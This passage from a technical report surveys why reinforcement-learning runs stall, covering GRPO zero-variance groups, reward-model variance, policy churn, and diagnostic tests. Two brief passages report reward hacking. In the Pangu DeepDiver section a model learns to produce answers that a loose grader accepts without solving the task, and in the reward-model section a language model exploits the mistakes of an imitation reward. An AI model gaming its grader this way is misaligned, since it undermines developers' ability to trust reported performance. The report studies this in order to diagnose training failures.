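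The food-and-water task provides similar evidence. At γ = 0.99, the best of the 5,196 candidates gave no extra reward for drinking, a natural subgoal, although the best reward function in an earlier study of a similar task did. It gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it wasn't, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This is the task measure, rescaled and shifted, and the shift is harmless here because every episode lasts 200 steps. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the task measure itself. An agent that already finds the real reward often enough may gain little from a bonus for subgoals.

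### Starting with a simpler reward

Many robot tasks need several reward terms, such as reaching a goal while saving energy. The full reward may favour the right policy, but an agent that hasn't learned the task can quickly increase its reward by standing still. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training agents in two stages, first with only the task reward and then with the other terms added.

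The experiments used 15 simulated control tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a penalty for large actions. At the highest penalty weight, a policy that earned 0.9 per step using moderate actions, with a penalty of 0.3, would net 0.6, while standing still would usually earn about 0. Agents that trained on the full reward from the start nevertheless often learned only to keep their actions small, for example when a robotic finger had to spin an object. Agents trained in two stages did as well or better at the task in nearly every case, and their advantage grew with the size of the penalty.

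Training switched to the second stage once the critic's ratings of the agent's choices had been above a set level for 20,000 steps. This worked at least as well as switching at a fixed time, though switching at fixed times also beat training without stages.

The first stage helped because it gave the agent a policy that already earned the task reward. When the researchers reset the networks at the switch, performance dropped substantially, while deleting the stored experience made little difference. Staging therefore solved a learning problem, but it can't correct a final reward that favours the wrong behaviour, such as the score in the boat race.

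The method also improved performance on a simulated delivery-style task in which a wheeled robot had to reach a goal, avoid obstacles and drive smoothly. The researchers didn't penalize collisions because, in their tests, a penalty mainly discouraged exploration and didn't improve the final policy.

The evidence is limited to simulations with four runs per setting. Staging had no effect on tasks that the agent couldn't learn even without penalties, and some agents that had succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Pathare and colleagues, who added reward terms in three stages and found this largely ineffective.

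## Language models: when every sampled answer gets the same reward

Language models often train on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which is even simpler than the first-stage reward in Freitag and colleagues' curriculum. The prompt is the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and then the episode ends. Discounting therefore can't favour a worse answer, and the model can't collect the same reward twice. Training can still stall, because a popular method compares each answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same prompt. When all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

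### How GRPO compares answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It works like PPO but without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage.

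Suppose one of eight answers is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is always zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either set the advantages to zero or add a small constant to σ. Either way, the reward contributes no gradient. The same happens if all eight answers are correct. A group in which every answer gets the same reward is called a zero-variance group.

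Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This penalty still has a gradient in a zero-variance group, but that gradient carries no information about which answers are right.

Changing the reward values for right and wrong answers doesn't help, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of −1 and 1 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, and the negative shift that helped on OneMax would do nothing here.

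### How often all the rewards are equal

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same reward is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

The formula gives the same result for very easy prompts (p = 0.99) and very hard ones (p = 0.01), but only the hard ones are a problem, because the model has almost nothing left to learn about the easy ones. At p = 0.01, with eight answers per group, only about one group in 13 contains a success. The other groups leave p unchanged, so the next group is just as likely to fail. Progress on related prompts may raise p, but otherwise the model first has to succeed by luck, as with other sparse rewards.

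Groups in which every answer is correct still waste computation. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system for reasoning models, found that the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising during training. Fewer prompts then contributed to each update, which made the gradient noisier.

Applying the formula to the average success rate can underestimate the share of zero-variance groups. If the model solves half its prompts 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, its average success rate is 50%. At G = 8, the formula gives 0.8% for that average, but the true share is 92%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the true share is always higher than this estimate when success rates differ between prompts. In one training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they measured a share of 69% with groups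 of four.

Larger groups don't eliminate the problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *EP-GRPO* that 58.8% of 16,882 training steps had zero-variance groups in a run on a harder set of maths problems with groups of eight. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. They take this as a sign that the problem doesn't go away as the model learns. But their count combines all-correct and all-wrong groups, and the share would also rise if the model were answering more prompts correctly every time.

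### Low variance means a small gradient

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare success, but the underlying gradient can still be tiny. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient of a prompt's average reward V, for rewards between −1 and 1:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · σ^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer in tokens, and J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The standard deviation σ now covers all the answers the model could give, weighted by probability, instead of one sampled group. If the model is right once in a million attempts, σ is about 0.001 and the last factor is 0.01.

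The limit holds even if the average reward is high, as long as the likely answers all have about the same reward. But a large σ doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

GRPO partly offsets the effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight answers with one success, this makes the update about three times as large, but it can't help a group with no successes. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) analyses a simplified version of GRPO and finds that the gradient is largest when the success rate p is 50%, where the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), is also largest.

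The 2023 study tested two older language models, GPT-2 and T5, on seven text tasks. In three of the tasks, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and barely varied between outputs. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the model often continued the passage instead of answering before it was trained on the task, so its likely outputs were all about equally bad. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards for these low-variation prompts much less than for other prompts.

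Poor exploration could also explain this, so the researchers built classification tasks with only a few possible labels, where they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained the models to spread their probability over certain labels. For some examples, they then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with the exact gradient, reinforcement learning didn't reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time. Supervised training on the correct labels reached a high reward quickly. The models learned slowly under reinforcement learning for the same reason as the softmax policies that rarely chose their best action.

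### Accurate rewards that slow training

When no program can check an answer, designers often train a reward model on people's preferences and usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not on the gaps between them, which determine the variance. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore give nearly the same reward to every answer that the language model is likely to write.

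Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. If it is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is 10 times higher. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

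To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward functions. They used a high-quality reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained five less accurate ones to imitate it. They also made a version of the true reward that ranked the answers identically but with smaller gaps between their scores. All the rewards had the same overall scale. The table shows four of them.

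| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Imitation trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imitation of the true reward even worked better than training on the true reward itself. The imitation lost this lead with longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall because the language model exploited the imitation's mistakes.

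After one pass, the correlation between variance and the gain in reward was 0.98 for the training reward and 0.83 for the true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation for the true reward to 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

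The main comparison used a policy-gradient method that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would enlarge small reward gaps within a group, so the slowdown may be weaker with GRPO. The division would also enlarge meaningless differences.

### A reward that was too strict

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a model to answer questions about a user's earlier conversations. Their single graphics processor limited them to groups of four. At first, the model earned the task reward only if its answer matched the reference answer exactly, and it earned none in several hundred steps. It still earned some reward, up to 0.2, for correct formatting, but that reward couldn't improve its answers.

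The researchers then switched to F1, a graded score that measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. By the fifth step, the average task reward was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so GRPO had differences in reward to learn from.

The wording of the answers may have been part of the problem. When the reference answer was "Spotify", one trained model wrote a 14-word sentence that named Spotify and mentioned the user's taste in music. A language-model judge gave the sentence 5 out of 5, but it would score 0 on exact match. Its F1 would be about 0.13, compared with 1 for the single word "Spotify", so the graded reward also favours short answers.

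Restoring the signal led to only small gains. The best training data raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.131 on one test and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another.

### A reward that became too loose

Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*, had the opposite problem. They trained a model to answer difficult questions with a web search engine, and used another language model as either a loose or a strict grader. The loose grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 and gave the full reward for a score of 6 or more. The strict grader judged each answer three times and required at least two positive verdicts.

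The loose reward made early training more stable, but progress stopped after about 80 steps. The researchers checked the learning rate, exploration, the search environment and the gradients, and found no obvious fault. They then continued training from step 80 to step 120, once with the strict grader and once with the loose one. Accuracy on their own test, WebPuzzle, rose from 29.1% to 37.6% with the strict grader. It barely changed with the loose grader, and fell by 7 points on a second test of 230 questions.

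Zero-variance groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, could explain the plateau. Suppose that early in training 20% of the answers to a prompt satisfy the loose grader and 2% satisfy the strict one. With eight answers per group, 17% of groups then have zero variance under the loose grader and 85% under the strict one. If the shares of satisfactory answers later rise to 95% and 40%, the loose grader produces more zero-variance groups than the strict one, 66% compared with 2%.

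However, a missing signal wouldn't explain the 7-point drop. The drop suggests that the loose grader was rewarding wrong answers, so the model had learned to produce answers the grader accepted instead of solving the task. The comparison also favours strict training, because the strict grader measured test accuracy.

### Sampling more answers and choosing prompts

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards zero-variance groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. The researchers added it last in a series of changes, and it brought the largest single gain on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. In a separate test on a baseline setup, the model reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

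Dynamic sampling can require much more computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating 3 to 9 times as many answers per batch. In *DAPO*'s setup, however, the longest answers take up most of the generation time, so extra samples may not slow training much.

The benefit of dynamic sampling may also fade. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that training went better without dynamic sampling. The paper attributes this to the removal of correct answers from a group, which leaves only worse ones to compare. This explanation doesn't fit dynamic sampling as *DAPO* defines it, which keeps or discards whole groups.

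Dynamic sampling rarely keeps groups from hard prompts, but the groups it discards would have contributed nothing to training anyway. The filter therefore doesn't change the existing imbalance toward problems of medium difficulty, which *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes to it. *Reinforce-Ada* tries to correct the imbalance by sampling more answers to harder prompts. If the probability of a correct answer is p = 0.01, the model needs 69 answers for an even chance of at least one success.

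*LEEPS* (2026) avoids the extra samples by choosing promising prompts before the model answers them. With any such selection, a prompt that looks too hard now may not be tried again after the model has improved.

### Partial credit

A graded reward can give different wrong answers different scores, but the model may get better at earning partial credit without ever solving the task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce a target string and rewarded them for how few edits separated their output from it, so a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match. One model, very unlikely to write the target at the start, raised its average reward to about 0.6 but never produced an exact match. Another model, more likely to write the target at the start, got fewer exact matches with the graded reward than with a right-or-wrong one.

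One solution is to use partial credit only at the beginning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models on programming problems that they had never solved. Rewarding the share of tests passed got them past all-zero rewards, but progress soon levelled off. The paper then switched to rewarding only solutions that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then suddenly jumped.

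*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for checkable sub-questions. When fewer than half of the sampled answers to a problem are correct, the model tries again with a list of sub-questions that lead up to the final answer. A sub-question counts only if all the earlier ones are right, so the model can't earn credit by guessing a later one. With four sub-questions, getting only the first two right earns 0.25, getting all four earns 0.5, and adding the correct final answer earns 1.

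This raised average accuracy by about 10 points over ordinary GRPO on four maths and science tests. The sub-questions also act as hints, so partial credit may not explain the whole gain. As a side effect of the rule, a correct final answer gets no reward if the first sub-answer is wrong.

### Easier problems and worked examples

Partial credit doesn't always help a model start learning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model on a graph-search task that it never solved at first. Methods that gave denser rewards, encouraged varied answers, or better credited individual steps all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training data worked, without any change to the algorithm.

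The researchers had to write their own versions of several methods and tested only one artificial task. Qu and colleagues found that mixing unrelated easy problems with hard maths problems can also hinder learning. Easy problems probably help only if the model learns something from them that it needs for the hard ones.

Training on worked examples is a more direct way to make good answers likely. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues first tried higher learning rates, more random sampling and entropy bonuses, but none of the nine settings beat the default training reward of 0.101. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the final reward about fivefold. With only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps, the model reached 96% of the reward it got after the full supervised phase. However, this approach requires someone to supply correct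 answers.

### Getting a signal from equal rewards

Another approach is to stop comparing answers with the group mean. Nie and colleagues set the advantage to 2r − 1, which is 1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one, so a group in which every answer is wrong still produces an update. With groups of four, this more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K. It also helped with a second model, but a check on harder problems was too small to be conclusive.

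Replacing the group mean with a fixed number doesn't change the direction of the gradient averaged over many samples, so the limit on the gradient when successes are rare still applies. The model also learns only what to avoid from a group of wrong answers. Some of what it avoids may be useful, since Yu and colleagues found that 51.5% of the reasoning steps in a sample of failed answers were correct.

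Yu and colleagues propose a signal for individual tokens, based on how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Whether the signal counts for or against an answer depends on the answer's advantage when rewards in the group differ, and on its raw reward when they are all equal. The model therefore still gets a signal from zero-variance groups, but a change in its confidence isn't evidence that a step is correct.

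*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives correct answers a bonus if they differ from earlier ones, so an all-correct group can still teach the model alternative solutions. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the model later continues from the partial answer that it wrote with the least uncertainty. Uncertainty is only weakly correlated with the chance of success (−0.23), so the chosen partial answer may not be a promising start.

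The novelty bonus accounted for most of the improvement. Used alone, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 4.0 points and the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts by 4.2 points. Restarting from partial answers, used alone, raised the first figure by 0.9 points and lowered the second by 1.2, probably because the model kept exploring similar solutions. Using both methods together raised the figures by 4.9 and 6.8 points.

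### Making more of rare successes

Even when a group contains a success, the update may not make full use of it. PPO and GRPO usually let a token's probability rise by at most 20% of its value in one round of updates, so a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 percentage points, while a token already at 90% is hardly affected. *DAPO* raises this limit to 28%, which added 2 points on AIME 2024.

*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the weight of negative advantages when most answers fail. In tests on finding faults in mobile networks, ignoring negative advantages led to answers averaging 16 tokens and a reward of 0.71, while giving them full weight led to a reward of 0.72. An intermediate weight that adapted to the share of successes worked best. Changing the weight doesn't help when every answer in a group fails, because the advantages are still zero.

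The table compares the measured gains.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling (*DAPO*) | AIME 2024 score | 42 | 50 |
| Credit for sub-questions (Liu and colleagues) | Average accuracy on four tests | 55.8% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training first (Razin and colleagues) | Training reward on NarrativeQA | 0.101 | 0.537 |
| Advantage of 2r − 1 (Nie and colleagues) | GSM8K accuracy | 28.4% | 73.8% |
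| Novelty bonus and restarts (Hu and colleagues) | Average accuracy on six tests | 47.1% | 52.0% |
| Less weight on failures (Sana and colleagues) | Final reward on network faults | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The remedies can't be ranked by the size of these gains, because the models, tests and baselines differ. *DAPO*'s baseline already included four other improvements, while the starting score of 28.4% was low for grade-school problems and left a lot of room for improvement. The remedies also suit different success rates. If the model never solves any of its prompts, dynamic sampling will never fill a batch, but worked examples or easier problems can still lead to a first success.

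## Finding out why a run has stalled

The right remedy for a stalled run depends on its cause, as it does for zero-variance groups. More exploration can help an agent that has never found a better policy, but not one whose training objective favours the policy it already has. Performance can level off in both cases, so researchers need other measurements and experiments to tell them apart.

### Measuring how much a policy changes

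The OneMax researchers counted D, the number of states in which the chosen action differed between two checkpoints. For policies that give each action a probability, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measure how much probability moves from some actions to others:

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

The sum in W counts moved probability twice, once for the action that loses it and once for the action that gains it, so W includes a factor of ½. W is then averaged over states. If both policies always choose a single action in each state, W is 1 where the action changed and 0 elsewhere. With all states weighted equally, the average is D divided by the number of states.

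Suppose a state has two actions and the first one's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The preferred action changes, but W is only 0.02. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 instead, the preferred action stays the same and W is 0.40.

Both measures depend on the interval between the two policies. The OneMax checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, so D measured only the net change over that time. An agent that alternates between two actions at every update has a D of 0 whenever the interval contains an even number of updates. Adding up the changes after each update avoids this, but the total depends on the batch size, because smaller batches produce more intermediate policies from the same data.

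D also depends on which states are included and how much each one counts. At n = 100, a random starting string has fewer than 35 correct bits in only about one run in a thousand, and the genetic algorithm never accepts a worse string, so the agent almost never visits the lowest third of the states. Yet a change there adds as much to D as a change anywhere else. An agent that always chooses λ = 1 spends about 171 of its 680 rounds in the last state, which makes up 1% of the average if all states count equally and 25% if they count by how often the agent visits them.

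Finally, neither measure reflects how much a change affects the return. With one bit left and no discounting, switching from λ = 8 to λ = 16 adds about one evaluation, while switching from λ = 8 to λ = 1 adds 84, yet each switch adds 1 to D. The change in return depends on the advantage of the new actions in the states that the new policy visits. If that advantage is zero, the policy can change in any number of states without getting better or worse.

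### Policy churn

Value-based agents with neural networks change their preferred actions far more often than they need to. Schaul and colleagues named this policy churn and measured it on 15 Atari games with DDQN and a larger agent called R2D2. They compared each network with a copy one update older, on states from the agent's stored experience. Each update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DDQN and 6% for R2D2.

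At a rate of 10% of states per update, the preferred action in the average state changes a million times over the 10 million updates of a typical DQN run. By contrast, exact dynamic programming solved a small game called Catch with an average of 0.09 changes per state. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was one.

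Churn also continued at about 5% of states per update after performance had levelled off, even in Pong, where the agent was arguably already playing optimally.

The researchers tested several possible causes. Churn stayed high when they stopped the training data from changing, and when they replaced Q-learning's moving targets with measured returns. Most switches were not between actions with the same effect. But churn dropped sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear part. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best values also reduced it. They concluded that the most likely cause is noisy updates to a deep network, where an update based on 32 stored steps can affect every state.

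Some of this noise helps the agent explore. With ε set to 0 after the first 2% of training, DDQN still did well on many games, because its policy changed often enough to try different actions. When the agent also chose its actions with a copy of the network that it replaced only every 120,000 frames, performance often collapsed. But replacing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so the agents' policies changed far more than exploration required.

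*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC as well. PPO's limit on policy change covers only the states in the current batch, so an update can push the probabilities in other states past the limit. To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth penalised changes in the network's outputs on a second batch of states. This improved the returns of DDQN and PPO on most tasks, especially with bigger networks. With a network four times as wide, the penalty raised PPO's score on a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917. For TD3 and SAC, penalising policy changes often helped, but penalising value changes helped only slightly.

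These gains don't contradict the exploration results if most churn is noise and agents need only a little churn. Tang and Berseth also argued that reducing churn should help networks stay able to learn. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) cites a follow-up from the same year by Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues that reduces churn to limit plasticity loss in continual learning.

How much a policy changes during training is weak evidence about why the agent has stopped improving. If the policy changes little, the agent may have converged on a good policy or become trapped in a poor one. If it changes a lot, the agent may be exploring, or noisy updates may be switching its actions back and forth. On OneMax with the scaled reward, PPO's policy kept changing throughout training, but this could have been due to noisy updates rather than a search for better policies.

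### Other measurements

Entropy, advantage variance and gradient size can narrow the possibilities, but each reading has both a harmless explanation and a worrying one.

| Reading | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | The agent has settled on good actions | It has committed to an inferior action |
| Many zero-variance groups | The model solves most prompts every time | It never solves them |
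| Small gradients | The policy is close to the best one | There are no rewards, or the best action is too rare |
| Large gradients | The policy is improving quickly | The updates are mostly noise |

A policy's **entropy** is high when it spreads probability over many actions. Entropy should normally fall as the agent learns, but it also falls when the agent gets stuck. In the three-action example from Mei and colleagues, it drops from about 0.6 after 50 updates to 0.1 after 250, as the agent settles on the second-best action. Entropy isn't informative for an ε-greedy agent. With ε = 0.2 and seven actions, it is about 0.77 in every state, whatever the agent has learned.

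**Advantage variance.** He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, track the share of zero-variance groups in each batch. Across 245 training configurations, this share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A small model on hard problems would have many zero-variance groups and low final accuracy even if those groups were not what held it back.

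A high share of groups with identical rewards can also be a sign of success. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), the groups with the least variation after training were mostly those with an average reward close to 1. The share is therefore more useful when researchers count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

The timing of a drop in advantage variance can also help explain a stall. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes this variance as steady early in training and treats a later downward drift as a sign of a weakening learning signal. In the run that Yu and colleagues analysed, the share of steps with zero-variance groups had reached 61.0% by the middle stage and barely rose after that.

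A small gradient doesn't mean that the agent has finished learning. In the three-action example, the gradient shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.01 in the first 250 updates, but the agent still needs thousands more to find the best action. A large gradient doesn't prove that the agent is improving, because it may be mostly noise. This is the case if two batches from the same policy give gradients that point in unrelated directions.

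Exploration also affects gradient size. Many PPO agents draw continuous actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gradient with respect to the mean is typically proportional to 1/σ, so it becomes ten times larger if σ shrinks tenfold and the advantages stay the same. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues examine how σ relates to plasticity loss. They note that many measurements correlate with plasticity loss but its causes remain unclear.

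**Success over time.** Comparing successive parts of training shows whether an agent never learned or learned and then got worse. In OneMax, for example, the share of good checkpoints fell from one part to the next. The kinds of failure can also change before the success rate falls. After each round of training, *EmbodyAgent* (2026) used 100 held-out tasks to test a model that writes and runs code. Fewer than five attempts per round ended in runtime errors in rounds 11 to 20, but the number rose steeply from round 21 and reached 63 to 69 in rounds 24 to 32. The success rate kept climbing until round 26, peaked at 40%, and ended at 34%.

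The researchers traced the problem to error messages that stayed in the model's context. Some attempts succeeded after repeated errors and earned a positive advantage, so training also reinforced the code that had caused the errors. Only counting each kind of failure separately revealed this early.

Small tests can produce false trends. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a comparison in which the ranking from 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500.

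### How well automatic tools find faults

Some tools watch these measurements during training and warn the developer when something looks wrong. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, tested one such tool on 11 faulty programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The tool identified 10 of the 12 known faults, or 83%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 95%.

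The faults were mostly coding errors and poor settings, such as an exploration rate that fell too quickly, so the test provides little evidence about reward functions that favour the wrong policy. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), an earlier catalogue, also lists missing exploration and badly chosen exploration rates. One of the two faults RLExplorer missed was an incorrectly computed discounted reward, although it did warn that learning was going badly. One fault it found was a discount factor of 1 in a pole-balancing task, the same setting that helped DDQN on OneMax.

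RLExplorer's rules can also flag good policies. By default, the tool warns when an agent repeats an action more than ten times in an episode. The baseline policy for OneMax at n = 100 would trigger this warning, because it uses only four values of λ in about 150 rounds. Bouchoucha and colleagues reviewed the extra warnings in their test and judged them relevant, but did not measure a false-alarm rate.

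In a second test, 15 people searched a program for five planted faults. They found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes without the tool, then another 3.13 in 10 minutes with it. They had already studied the program when they started using the tool, which probably explains part of the difference.

Tools that learn to recognise faults from examples work less well on unfamiliar programs. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) used 5,542 training records from 38 deep-learning programs. Some measurements helped detect a mismatch between training and validation within a program, but they were much less useful on programs the tool had not been trained on.

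Fixed thresholds can also fail. The diagnosis that Wang and colleagues gave language models included a rule for plateaus that applied only after 1,000 episodes. Their trial runs on the grid tasks lasted 500 episodes, so the rule never applied to them.

### An order of tests

Changing one part of the training and seeing what happens gives stronger evidence about why a run has stalled than only watching it. *FARL* (2026) describes a system in which language models design and debug training setups, and each diagnosis includes a prediction of what a change will do. The system then tests that change with everything else fixed, and checks that the run used the intended programs and settings before interpreting the result.

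The order below was put together for this report from separate studies and is not an established procedure. It starts with the test that takes the least effort and assumes someone knows a better policy than the agent's. Before that test, a quick run on an easy task can rule out basic coding errors.

| Test | Result | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Score both policies under the training objective | The stalled policy scores higher | Rewards or discount factor |
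| | The better policy scores higher | Exploration or learning |
| Supply good experience | The agent improves | Exploration |
| | It doesn't improve | Network, algorithm or objective |
| Restart from the better policy | The agent keeps it | Difficulty reaching that policy |
| | It loses the policy while its training return rises | Rewards or discount factor |
| | It loses the policy while its training return falls | Unstable learning |
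| Retrain a fresh network on the same data | Performance improves | Plasticity loss |
| | Performance doesn't improve | Data, algorithm or objective |
| Vary the discount factor | Performance improves where the policies' ranking switches | Discount factor |
| | Performance doesn't change | Probably another cause |

**Scoring both policies** needs no training. The designer runs them in the same environment and computes their returns with exactly the rewards and γ used in training, including any shaping, clipping or constant offset. For a language model, the equivalent is to run known correct answers through the grader. When all rewards are zero, Verma recommends checking the program that extracts the final answer.

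The comparison should start from late states as well as from the beginning. At γ = 0.99, a difference that arises 300 steps into an episode shrinks to 5% of its size when measured from the start, but it still determines what the agent learns to do at that point. The comparison also needs enough runs to average out noise. In the last state of OneMax, the expected returns of λ = 1 and λ = 8 differ by about 18. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 8, so a reliable comparison needs several hundred runs.

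If the better policy scores higher, the objective still isn't fully cleared, because a third policy could score higher than both and perform badly.

One test is to let a better policy choose the actions in some episodes and train the agent on the results. If the agent then improves, it was probably missing the right data. If it doesn't, as with the DDPG agents that stayed stuck even when trained on ideal samples, poor exploration can't be the only problem.

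The agent should keep acting for itself in the other episodes. Schaul and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which agents failed to learn from data that another agent had collected, even when both used the same algorithm. An agent that never acts can't discover that it has overestimated an action, so it could fail this test because it lacks experience of its own. PPO normally learns only from its own recent actions, so for PPO it is easier to start some episodes in states that the better policy reaches.

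If a better policy is known, the designer can train the network to imitate it and then resume normal training. If the agent keeps the policy, the original problem was reaching it, because the agent explored poorly or committed too early to another action. If the agent loses the policy while its training return rises, it is probably moving toward behavior that its objective rewards more. A falling return suggests noisy or unstable updates.

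An actor-critic agent also needs a critic that fits the new policy. An untrained critic can give misleading advantage estimates and damage a good policy within a few updates, so the critic should train first while the policy stays fixed.

The simplest retraining test is to train a new network on the agent's stored experience. If the new network learns a better policy than the old one did from the same data, the old network had probably lost some of its ability to learn.

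Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a more controlled version. They take a saved copy of the agent, freeze the last layers of its network, h, and add two identical copies of a new set of layers, g₁ and g₂. The output becomes

h(x) + g₁(x) − g₂(x)

Training then changes only g₁ and the network's early layers. The two new parts cancel at first, so adding them doesn't change the agent's predictions. The number of trainable parameters also stays the same. A complete reset would immediately change the agent's behaviour and might lead it to explore, which would make any improvement harder to interpret.

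The researchers tried this with DDQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. In Phoenix, the original agent had stopped improving, and the new layers doubled its final score. In Assault, the new layers made no difference. At a score of about 2,800, that game begins to require an action that was not useful before, so the researchers attributed the plateau to poor exploration. The test leaves the early layers in place, so it could miss damage to them.

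**Varying the discount factor (γ)** is the last test because it requires complete new training runs. Before starting them, the designer can score the two policies at several values of γ to predict where their ranking will switch. On OneMax, the switch calculated for the last state fell within the interval of γ where DDQN improved most.

If a higher γ improves the run without a predicted switch, the improvement is weaker evidence that the objective was the problem, because γ also changes the size of the values, the noise in the returns and how optimistic the starting estimates are. A lack of improvement isn't conclusive either, because a higher γ can correct the objective and still make the returns too noisy to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues explain PPO's failure on OneMax this way.

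### When no better policy is known

If a run got worse, an earlier checkpoint may hold a better policy than the final one. The designer has to retest the best-scoring checkpoints on new episodes, as the OneMax researchers did, because some will have scored well by luck.

An agent that never had a better policy may still have had better episodes. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the best episodes the agent has ever had with the average performance of its current policy. A large gap means that the agent found good behaviour but didn't learn to repeat it. A small gap suggests that exploration is the problem, because the agent has never done much better than it does now. In Berseth's experiments, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned policy, which suggests that learning was often the main problem.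 Adding exploration bonuses or enlarging the network widened the gap.

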